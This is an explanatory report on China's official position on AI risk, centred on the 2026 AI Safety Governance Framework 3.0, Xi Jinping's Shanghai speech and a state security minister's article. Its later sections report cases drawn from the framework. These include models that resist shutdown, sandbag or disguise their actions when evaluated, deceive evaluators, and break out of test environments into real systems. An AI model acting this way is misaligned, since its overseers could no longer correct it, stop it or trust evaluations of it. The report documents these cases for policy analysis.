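# China's position that AI risks can be managed without slowing development: Framework 3.0 and the autumn of 2026

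## Background: the documents, the institutions and the events of 2026

China's official position is that artificial intelligence (AI) carries serious risks, but that experts can identify them and the state can manage them while development continues. The most detailed statement of this position is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (Framework 3.0), a guidance document that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, published on 14 September 2026. On the same day, China's foreign ministry criticised a recent essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, who had argued for a worldwide slowdown in AI development.

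China's position is that AI is powerful and that its dangers can be identified and ranked. It holds that technical standards, testing under state authority and supervised trials can limit those dangers, and that open models, which anyone can download, let other countries share the gains. Development, in this view, should continue in the meantime. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes promoting innovation the first task and preventing risk the point that governance starts from and returns to.

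The texts differ from the summary that AI is "fully controllable". In July President Xi Jinping called on countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control", which states a duty but leaves open whether anyone can fulfil it. Framework 3.0 goes further, saying in its preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself and that people should watch closely whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control.

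### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A slowdown, which some proposals call pacing, is a deliberate reduction in how fast developers make frontier AI more capable. It need not affect the everyday use of existing AI.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as email, code or payments. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only when somebody acts on it, but an agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting a file or sending a payment by mistake. Chinese regulators now give a great deal of attention to agents and to embodied AI, which is AI that runs a robot, a vehicle or another physical machine.

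An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. Chinese officials usually call open-weight models "open source", a term that in stricter usage also covers a program's code and often the data behind it.

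Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, where the system does what its user wants and the harm comes from the user. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the control of China's Communist Party.

The hardest word to translate is *anquan* (安全), which can mean safety, in the sense of no accidents, or security, in the sense of no attack or subversion. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the term covers everything from the extreme risks that English speakers discuss as "AI safety" to the hacking of models and the policing of politically sensitive text. The first two editions of the framework have "safety" in their official English titles, while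 the translators of Xi's July speech wrote "secure and controllable" in one place and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. The stock Chinese phrase behind such wording is *anquan kekong* (安全可控). Depending on the context, an official who asks for AI to meet that condition may be concerned about a model that resists its operators, a model that a foreign service has tampered with, or a model that produces forbidden political content.

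### Who speaks for China

Xi has final authority, as president and as head of the Communist Party. Lower bodies also build language from his speeches into their documents, as happened in 2026. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he asked four questions, beginning with how people are to get along with thinking machines. Xi's *Full text* (2026), the English version that the state news agency Xinhua published that day, also lists laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response as remedies. Two months later, Framework 3.0 was presented as a search for the right answers to the four questions, and the last of its five principles repeats his list almost word for word.

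In Sheehan and Singer's view, no Chinese regulator has more power over AI, data and the internet than the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) works under the CAC and writes many of China's technical standards for AI. According to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), under the CAC's guidance TC260 organised research institutes, companies and specialist bodies, including the CAC's own data and technology centre, to draft Framework 3.0, and then issued it. News reports often credit the framework to the CAC or to the Chinese government.

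The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and regulates the technology industry, so it has a stake in the growth of the firms it supervises.

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's intelligence services and secret police. On 13 September, one day before the framework came out, he published an article on AI risk in the CAC's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six major risks and put the threat to "political security" first. In Chinese official usage, that term means the security of the Party's rule and the political system. Chen also wanted the country to build a system for preventing and controlling AI risks quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His article shows how the security services rank the dangers,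 but it does not set rules for companies.

Two other ministries deal with foreigners. The foreign ministry speaks for the government at regular press conferences. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied to Amodei there with a warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Castillo and Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. The commerce ministry handles trade, including much of the argument with Washington over AI chips. It described the essay as proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony", according to Stan's (2026) *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, which takes the remark from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper.

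The commerce ministry also has a part in the talks with the United States. Its spokesperson He Yadong announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later, news emerged that Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed on a separate dialogue. The two governments use different names for its subject. Xinhua wrote of "artificial intelligence", whereas the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

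Scholars and laboratory heads carry less authority than any of these bodies, though headlines sometimes suggest otherwise. The headline *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), for example, refers to AI experts who rejected the calls at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told the forum that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the remark from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. Remarks by an adviser of Gao's rank give a fair idea of what policymakers hear, but they do not commit the state. Xinhua's report from the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), covers university cooperation and the need for clear legal rules but does not mention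 the dispute over a slowdown.

### Three editions of the framework

TC260 has published an edition of its AI safety framework every September since 2024, each time during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. The stated purpose of the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had proposed earlier, and to build agreement on AI safety among governments, companies and researchers. The second edition kept the first edition's structure and added a method for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes the third edition as a response to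 agents that now perform tasks, where earlier models only answered questions.

| Edition | Date | Issuer | Main content or additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Risks inherent in the technology; risks in its use |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | TC260, with the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT-CC) | Derivative risks, such as job losses; grading of risks; principles for trustworthy AI |
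| 3.0 | 14 September 2026, at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan | TC260 | Separate treatment of agents and embodied AI; a risk management scheme for agents |

Accounts of the first edition differ slightly. Wen dates the class of derivative risks to 2025, while the newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, counts three types of risk in the 2024 edition. The difference is mostly in how the risks are classified, since by the newsletter's account the first edition already mentioned job losses and an AI that escapes human control.

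Framework 3.0 contains a Chinese text followed by an English one. After the preface come five chapters:

- Chapter 1 lays down five principles, which run from tolerance for innovation to the prevention of loss of control.
- Chapter 2 sorts the risks into three classes: flaws in the models, algorithms, data and computing equipment; dangers that arise when people put AI to use; and secondary effects on society, up to AI's escape from human control.
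- Chapter 3 gives technical measures for each class of risk.
- Chapter 4 turns to governance, including regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where new products run under relaxed rules and within defined limits.
- Chapter 5 offers safety guidelines to the people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI.

Three appendices follow, on the grading of risks, the management of risks from agents, and the basic principles of trustworthy AI. The appendix on agents is by far the longest.

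None of this is legally binding, though Martin notes that under separate rules, AI services for the public in China must already pass a government security review and register before launch. Companies would still be unwise to ignore the framework. Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, and what followed the earlier editions supports that expectation. Sheehan and Singer found that within four months of the first edition, TC260 had released a draft plan of the standards needed to put it into practice, and that by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after the second edition, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

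The two analysts concluded from the same record that the framework's second edition was aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and only secondarily at foreign governments. The third edition gives more room to diplomacy in at least one respect, since its principles include a role for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body that China founded in 2026. Even so, the framework is better evidence of what Chinese regulators plan to do than a speech for foreign guests would be.

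### From July to December 2026

- 17 July: Xi speaks at the World AI Conference and announces that WAICO has come into being in Shanghai.
- 12 September: Amodei publishes his essay, which also asks Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.
- 13 September: Chen Yixin's article on AI risks appears in the CAC's journal.
- Mid-September: Xi proposes an open-source AI community at the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to InternetUA's *ШІ загрожує безпеці Китаю* (2026).
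- 14 September: TC260 releases Framework 3.0 in Jinan.
- 14 September: In Beijing, the foreign ministry answers Amodei.
- 14 September: Trump calls the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy", the Associated Press reports in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).
- 24 September: The commerce ministry announces that China and the United States have held a first dialogue on AI.
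- 26 September: Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carries the results of Xi's state visit to the United States: an AI dialogue, with its next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
- 17 November: Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of senior officials' talks at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), reports an "important consensus" on AI among its members, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).
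- November: APEC meets in Shenzhen; NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), a discussion by an American committee on relations with China, covers a summit of Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin as well as US–China AI safety.
- 24 November: In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.
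- 2 December: The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore hold their forum on AI cooperation and governance in Hong Kong, where Gao and other Chinese experts reject a slowdown.

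## What Chinese leaders mean by keeping AI under human control

Xi Jinping gave his fullest public account of what he wants from AI on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. His most detailed earlier remarks on AI came from study sessions of the Politburo, one of the Party's top decision-making bodies, and outsiders saw only summaries of them. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies makes this point in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the conference. In the July speech, Xi used the phrase "loss of control" (失控), which, as far as Arcesati knows, he had not applied specifically to AI before.

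### The Shanghai speech

Xi began by comparing AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He then put four questions that he said humanity has to answer. In the Chinese text of the speech they all have the same form:

- When machines begin to think, how are people to get along with them?
- When algorithms take part in decisions, what will guarantee security?
- When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
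- When the divide keeps widening, how can AI benefit everyone?

He answered with four "observations", which the official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), gives in full. He said countries should seize a rare historic opportunity, encourage open source and use AI in every industry. They should make sure AI is secure and controllable. They should not let it wear away the differences between civilisations. They should also agree on common rules, with an important role for the United Nations and help for developing countries.

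Xi's line on human control comes in his observation on security. He said AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity" and that governments should take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks", meaning roughly the risks in the technology itself and those that follow from its effects. He then turned to the legal and technical remedies that Framework 3.0 later copied, which are meant to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). In the next sentence, he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to stop placing one country's security above that of others, which is China's usual complaint about American limits on technology exports. Xinhua's news summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), puts the call for human control and this complaint in a single sentence.

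Framework 3.0 takes its guiding principle from the observation on security. Its fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, repeats the line about human control. Xi made the point again in Washington in September.

### Should, can and does

Three claims are easy to confuse here: that people should keep AI under control, that they can, and that they already do.

Xi's speech makes the first claim. The passage uses "should" in English and a single 要, "must", in Chinese. The English has countries "put in place" laws, monitoring and emergency response, but the Chinese wording (推动构建) is weaker and means to push forward the building of them. Since governments still have to build these systems, they cannot be what keeps AI under control today.

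Xi treated keeping AI under control as a duty, which assumes that people can do it, but he did not argue that they can. Near the end he asked his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", which assumes that such measures can work and that the existing ones are not good enough. He came closest to saying that AI is already controllable when he described China's own policy, but he still presented this as an aim. He said the government is continuously improving its laws, mechanisms and ethical principles "to make sure that AI is safe, secure and controllable". An interview with Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, has the same "must" in its headline, China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026).

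Two official texts from September suggest that AI is not yet fully under human control. Framework 3.0 warns that AI might outrun human foresight and control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in an article that AI's rapid development has broken through the traditional framework for governing technology. He added that laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms frequently lag behind in practice, which makes effective constraints and supervision hard to establish.

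### Four senses of control

The word "controllable" (可控) is as elastic as *anquan*. Besides politics and cybersecurity, Arcesati writes, it can refer to a preference for domestic technology. To judge the official position, it helps to separate four senses:

- **Technical control:** operators can stop a system and correct it.
- **Legal control:** some person or organisation answers for what the system does.
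- **Political control:** the Party keeps command of information and social order.
- **Human control:** people as a whole keep the decisions that matter.

Xi's word for "human" was 人类, humankind, which best fits the last of these. An essay published in the Party's top theory journal the day before he spoke supports the same reading. Arcesati writes that the essay, taken at face value, suggests the Party leans towards a wide definition of human control that includes preserving human judgement, subjectivity and power. The remedies in the speech are narrower. Laws mainly serve legal control, while monitoring and emergency response could serve technical or political control, depending on what officials monitor and what they treat as an emergency.

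These senses of control often apply together, since a company that can switch off its product can also obey a court or ministry that tells it to. In harder cases, an AI system may be under control in one sense but not in another.

| Case | Technical | Legal | Political | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system resists shutdown | Lost | Survives on paper if the law names someone responsible | At risk | At risk |
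| A model's copies are beyond its maker's reach | Each user can stop one copy; nobody can stop them all | Weak across borders | Partly survives inside the model | Depends on who runs the copies |
| A system obeys the state and harms the people it watches | Kept | Weak if the state answers only to itself | Kept | Lost for those people |

If an AI system resisted shutdown, a court could still fine the company that built it, so legal control would survive formally, but the fine would not stop the system. Political control would last only as long as the system happened to act within the Party's limits.

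When anyone can download a model, political control can outlast technical control. The developer no longer controls the copies, but the limits on what the model will discuss are partly in the weights, so they are copied too. The researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, cites a chatbot in Uganda whose makers had adapted it from Qwen-3, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. It repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Some foreign firms that deployed a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, tried to remove its bias in the Party's favour, and some of those attempts failed. Other firms did not try. The political settings are only a default, however, because users with the skill and motivation can retrain a model.

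An AI system that obeys the state can be a success in the technical sense, because engineers can stop and correct it, and in the political sense, because officials are satisfied with it. But the people officials use it on have no say. Whether it counts as "under human control" depends on whether the officials who run it can represent humanity.

Legal control is the least settled of the four, in China as elsewhere. Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America attended the smaller forums at the Shanghai conference, where a main theme was how to govern AI agents. In the DigiChina collection, she lists questions such as whether agents should have legal status, including liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity cards from manufacture until they are taken out of service.

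### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin's article shows which of these senses matters most to the security services. Its title calls for a strong security barrier for AI and for AI's sound and orderly development. Caixin gives the title in Chinese, and the translator David Cowhig (2026) gives it in English in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

Chen opens with Xi's instructions, which he arranges under eight headings. Officials are to treat AI as a strategic industry, rely on China's own strength and concentrate on applications. Innovation, in Cowhig's translation, is "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". After this come the risks, which Chen puts in the following order:

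1. **Political security.** By June 2026 AI products had more than 500 million users in China, and the models handled over 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that they read and write) a day. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours and stir up antagonism.
2. **Cyberattack.** AI speeds up the search for software flaws and the writing of malicious code. Chen's examples are two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and he fears for China's critical infrastructure.
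3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence services use AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information. Chinese users add to the leaks when they put sensitive material into foreign products. Open-source agents such as one with the nickname "lobster", a craze in early 2026, have let outsiders take over devices remotely.
4. **Monopoly.** Certain countries use export blacklists, technical standards and closed models to hold back others in the name of national security.
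5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify bias, automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and the law cannot keep up.
6. **Warfare.** Advantage goes to whoever has the algorithms that perceive, judge and strike most precisely. In the conflict of the United States and Israel with Iran, Chen writes, AI moved from a supporting role to a key one.

None of the six passages describes an AI system escaping from its operators. Four of them (politics, hacking, spying and war) are about what hostile people or states do with AI, though Martin points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of having used the two American models to hack China. The passage on monopoly is about dependence on foreign technology, which matches one of Arcesati's meanings of "control", the preference for domestic technology. The passage on social governance, which covers opaque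 algorithms and gaps in responsibility, is the closest to the technical and legal meanings.

To address these problems, Chen wants closer coordination between government departments, stronger security reviews and a platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warning, China Daily reports. He also wants faster work on laws that cover AI from research to use, and more research on chips, software and the basic principles of the technology. The chip and software research would reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers as much as it would reduce accidents. None of the remedies in China Daily's summary calls for slower development.

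Foreign commentators took the article as a guide to what Beijing fears. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, observes that it does not mention human extinction. She thinks the fear behind it is that AI will help people tear society apart before any rogue system does. Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a French translation with commentary, concludes that the Party worries most about losing control of the political process.

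Both readings fit the text, but a minister of state security would naturally write about subversion and spies, which explains some of the emphasis. Framework 3.0 does list AI escaping human control among its risks. The two documents show that China's security services and its drafters of technical standards stress different dangers, and neither document alone gives the official ranking.

### Evidence that the technical sense is meant too

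In Chinese documents, "control" means more than censoring what people do with AI. The strongest evidence is Xi's own wording. Arcesati thinks his phrase "loss of control" is best understood as the risk of AI systems going wrong, and she notes that he had already raised the alarm in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. His mention of "inherent" risks could reflect concern about flaws in how models are designed. His first question was also about machines that think, rather than about how people use them.

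Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, writes in the DigiChina collection that earlier speeches by Chinese leaders tended to put safety last or mention it only out of duty. In July Xi gave it a prominent place, a few days after discussing it at more length than usual at a national science conference. Lu attributes this change to the progress of Chinese models, which used to lag, making the dangers of the most advanced systems seem distant, and are now approaching the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, since a country that wants to lead on AI governance gains from appearing to share others' concerns.

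Xi's speech shows no concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want from it. Arcesati finds no clear sign, there or in other policy signals, that China's leaders see alignment as the international safety community does. An official who thinks of loss of control as a malfunction will ask for monitoring, alarms and an off switch. Alignment researchers worry about a system capable enough to deceive the monitors, and the speech offers little to deal with that case. Framework 3.0 goes into more technical detail than a speech can, so it is a better test of how far official thinking has gone.

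### Control and speed

Chinese leaders deny that they have to choose between controlling AI and developing it quickly. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". In the Chinese text, he introduces the comparison by saying that China gives equal weight to development and security, but in the official English version he says only that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

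A more important difference is that only the Chinese version ties what people must do to how fast AI advances. The English reads "With AI advancing at a staggering speed", and then lists what people must do. The Chinese uses the construction 越…越 ("the more, the more") to say that the faster AI advances, the more accurately people must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how strictly to regulate, and the more promptly they must improve the measures against loss of control. This wording treats the pace of AI as given and requires control to speed up to match it, and does not include slowing AI until control catches up as an option.

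The best-known version of the argument comes from Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. In Davos, he compared AI to driving on a highway, where a driver without reliable brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that he rejected the idea that development and safety contradict each other. He also called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect.

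Ding's comparison does not settle the dispute over a slowdown. He is right that brakes make fast driving possible, but a driver who has not yet tested the brakes should go slowly, so an advocate of a slowdown could use the same comparison. The disagreement is about whether brakes for the most advanced AI exist. Chen's complaint that the law keeps falling behind suggests that legal brakes, at least, do not.

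### Whose control?

Human rights critics have a different objection. They ask who would hold control, and over whom, if China did keep its AI systems firmly under control.

China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since 2023, shows part of what Chinese leaders mean by control. It requires providers and users to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion or harms the national image. According to Wang, developers must therefore keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter what their models produce. She cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions on Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi, or answered them in the state's terms. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that a series of standards the CAC released in March 2025, whose stated purpose was AI safety, wrote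 the Party's information controls into technical rules.

Surveillance is the graver example. Wang cites research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, which found that China uses language models in minority languages to deepen surveillance and control of ethnic minorities at home and abroad. A law on ethnic unity, in force since the summer of 2026, may extend the practice. It makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad. Their argument is an inference about future enforcement, so it is weaker evidence than the institute's findings about existing systems. Such a system would be an example of the third case in the table above, because its operators could stop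 and correct it and it would obey them, but the people under surveillance could not refuse it.

Beijing replies by appealing to sovereignty. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023, calls on everyone to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and in his observation on civilisations Xi calls for respect for each country's culture. On this view, each state decides on behalf of its people how AI may act within its borders, and foreign critics who want to set the terms are themselves overreaching. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks this argument will appeal to the many countries without a frontier laboratory. She also writes in the DigiChina collection that she doubts Beijing would extend the principle to Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data.

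The reply works against outsiders but is less convincing for people inside China, because it assumes that the state speaks for them. Wang points out that China's 2025 action plan on global AI governance promises privacy and data security but does not address access to information or freedom of expression, which people would need to dispute a decision about AI. In a later article, *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), she argues that the debate in China is quiet because of "control, not consent". If so, the lack of public opposition to official AI policy is not evidence that people support it.

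The gap between China's calls for human control and its willingness to commit to it is easier to see in military AI. In September 2024 China declined to endorse a blueprint for ethical, human-centred use of military AI that dozens of countries backed at a summit in Seoul. Wang reports that neither China nor the United States joined the declaration at the next summit, in Spain in early 2026. The American refusal suggests that great powers are reluctant to commit themselves on military AI, whatever their political system.

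The rights objection does not bear on whether Chinese engineers can stop a system that goes wrong. A government may be good at that and still use AI against its own citizens, and a freer country may fail at it even though it protects its citizens' rights. But even if the official position's technical claims hold, "human control" will mean control by the people as a whole only if they have some means of overruling the officials who exercise it.

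## Which risks Framework 3.0 recognises

TC260's Framework 3.0 sorts AI risks into three classes, each based on a different description of AI. AI is the latest product of information technology, so its models, algorithms, data and computing equipment inevitably have weaknesses, which are called inherent risks (内生). AI is also a tool for raising productivity, and people can use it carelessly, excessively or maliciously, which creates application risks (应用). Finally, AI is a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, so it affects social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control. These are derivative risks (衍生), which the official English version sometimes translates as "secondary".

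The division between flaws and uses is common in Chinese research. Jia, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, trace the risks of language models to two triggers, the model's internal complexity and its interaction with the outside world. A developer can repair a flaw, and a company or the police can stop a misuse. It is harder to say who could reverse a decline in jobs or regain control of an AI system that had escaped human control.

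The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" in Xi's July speech is 内生和衍生风险 in Chinese. TC260 uses the same two words for flaws in the technology and for its wider effects. According to Wen in China Daily, the framework had both classes by 2025, so Xi's speechwriters may have borrowed the committee's vocabulary. This makes the phrase weaker evidence for Arcesati's suggestion, in the DigiChina collection, that Xi worries about model design.

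### Flaws in models, data and computing

Framework 3.0 lists 17 inherent risks, many of them familiar weaknesses of machine learning. It says models invent facts because they learn about a complicated world from limited data, and their statistical judgements cannot be absolutely reliable. Deep-learning algorithms are opaque, so engineers struggle to trace an error to its cause or to hold anyone responsible for it.

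Seven of the entries concern data. They include careless labelling, training data with no record of its legality, and poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material in the training data or in the documents a deployed model retrieves. One entry with no counterpart in the 2024 edition covers synthetic, or computer-generated, data. If developers repeatedly add it to the training set without checking it, a model can drift away from reality, lose information about rare cases and accumulate errors.

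Framework 3.0 discusses alignment, which Xi's speech left out. Its entry on unreliable safety mechanisms says that insufficient "safety alignment" during training leaves a model without a proper grasp of safety rules, then covers the separate weaknesses of closed and open models. Another entry warns that false or biased training data harms the alignment of a model's values and can even make it produce illegal information. In China, illegal information includes forbidden political content, so "alignment" here covers obedience to the censor as well as to the model's operator. The technical experts behind the framework evidently know the concept better than the speech would suggest. Both entries, though, treat misalignment as a training defect that better training should fix.

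The last entry in the class is about foreign governments. TC260 lists as a safety risk that "certain countries" use technological monopoly, export controls and other one-sided measures to cut the global supply chain for AI, threatening the supply of chips, software, tools and services. This follows from the broad meaning of *anquan*, since a hospital or power company that depends on an AI system has a security problem if the chips or cloud services behind it disappear. But this risk differs in kind from the others in the class, because a shortage of chips does not make a model more likely to deceive its users or leak their data.

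Amodei's plan for making AI safer included continued US restrictions on chip sales, which this entry in China's framework treats as a risk to AI safety. TC260 made the same complaint in almost the same words in the 2024 edition, but without mentioning services. In that edition, it also told Chinese developers to comply with export control requirements when they supply models and algorithms abroad, so it objects to other countries' controls rather than to export controls in general.

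### Agents, robots and cyberattacks

In the application class, AI agents and robots each have a heading of their own. The four entries on agents follow the parts of which an agent consists:

- **Identity and permissions.** An operator gives an agent too much access, or an attacker takes over its credentials.
- **Planning.** An agent misunderstands what its user wants, or drifts away from the task.
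- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with a program or service that the agent relies on.
- **Memory.** An agent stores something false or something that it should not have kept, and acts on it later.

Framework 3.0's entries on embodied AI start with perception. A change in the light or a deliberately false signal can mislead a robot's sensors, and the robot may then injure somebody or disrupt a production line. Framework 3.0 also lists emotional dependence on humanlike machines, and accidents for which the law names nobody responsible. The last risk it lists involves robots and vehicles that work in groups, in warehouses or on roads, where one faulty machine can set off failures throughout the system.

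A third heading covers cyberattacks, where Framework 3.0 describes a change in the balance between attack and defence. Attackers with little skill can now produce complex attacks by instructing AI in ordinary language. Many defences still depend on fixed rules and samples of known attacks. Framework 3.0 says these defences may fail structurally, so patching them one by one would not be enough. Countries and organisations with weaker AI will be more exposed.

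Unlike the risks described so far, the last entry on cyberattacks involves neither an identifiable point of failure nor a person with bad intentions. Framework 3.0 says that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may break the rules, form the intention to attack a network by itself and carry the attack out. In severe cases, this could cause a large-scale incident without warning. TC260 defines application risks as mistaken, excessive or malicious use, yet the user in this example has asked for nothing wrong.

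Box 2 gives the reasoning behind the entry. Models have become much better at writing code and long-term planning, and agents now have access to networks, programs and files. When a model's behavioural limits, isolation and monitoring are all inadequate, a fault in its reasoning can lead directly to a real action. According to the box, advanced models have repeatedly carried out multi-step simulated attacks on their own, broken the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks. It attributes this to insufficient safeguards, which implies that sufficient ones are possible.

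The second edition of the framework gives concrete examples of social risks in the derivative class. Sheehan and Singer quote its warnings that demand for traditional labour will fall significantly and that reliance on AI could erode people's capacity for independent learning and research. The edition also raises ethical risks in biology and genetics, where AI makes sensitive information easier to obtain. These are slow changes that would happen even if every AI system worked as its makers intended. The same class includes AI's escape from human control, which resembles them only in that it also affects society as a whole.

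### The passages on loss of control

The preface's warning that AI might outrun human foresight and control rests on Framework 3.0's claim that AI has already shown a self-accelerating tendency. Models and algorithms, it says, learn and optimise by themselves and improve themselves recursively, meaning that AI helps to build a better AI, which then helps to build a better one still. Framework 3.0 treats this tendency as a fact but leaves its outcome open, and calls for attention and vigilance in response.

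Amodei had written something similar two days before. *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (Zhang, 2026) quotes his essay as saying that AI's ability to build its successors has grown since about the summer and, without restraint, could exceed people's ability to understand and control these systems. On 22 September OpenAI stated that fully autonomous self-improvement had not yet happened and that developers should not pursue it until it is safe. Framework 3.0 is consistent with this, since it describes a tendency rather than a completed loop. The Chinese standards committee and the American company heads describe the risk in similar terms but differ over what to do about it.

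The idea was not new to Chinese leaders either. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the World AI Conference by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

A more specific passage comes in the inherent class, in an entry on behaviour that departs from expectations. To complete a task, a model may break rules, acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation and get around safety protections. It may even deceive the people who evaluate it, conceal its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Box 1 adds cases that the drafters take from industry reports:

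- Individual models refused to stop when users told them to shut down, interfered with the means of stopping them and carried on with the task.
- Individual models recognised that they were undergoing an evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or disguised what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems outside.

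The drafters name no company, but the last case fits a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Zhang, the agents were looking for the answers to the problems they had to solve. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also mentions that in August Kimi K3, a model by the Beijing company Moonshot, got past the boundaries of a British government test environment.

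The evidence in Box 1 is second-hand, and the drafters' phrase "individual models" (个别模型) suggests that such behaviour is rare. They nevertheless warn that as models become more autonomous, safety constraints may fail and models may evade human intervention. They write that this puts in doubt whether people can control a system while it operates, whether they can interrupt it, and whether safety evaluations work. The drafters thus acknowledge that a model can undermine its own evaluation, although their official text relies on state evaluation.

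The first principle in chapter 1 lists dangers to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) among the risks that call for prompt measures, whereas the 2024 list had only national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. The chapter also calls for active study of common guidelines for the catastrophic risks (灾难性风险) of AI, a term that it does not define and that the 2024 principles did not contain. It omits a line from the 2024 text about safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests.

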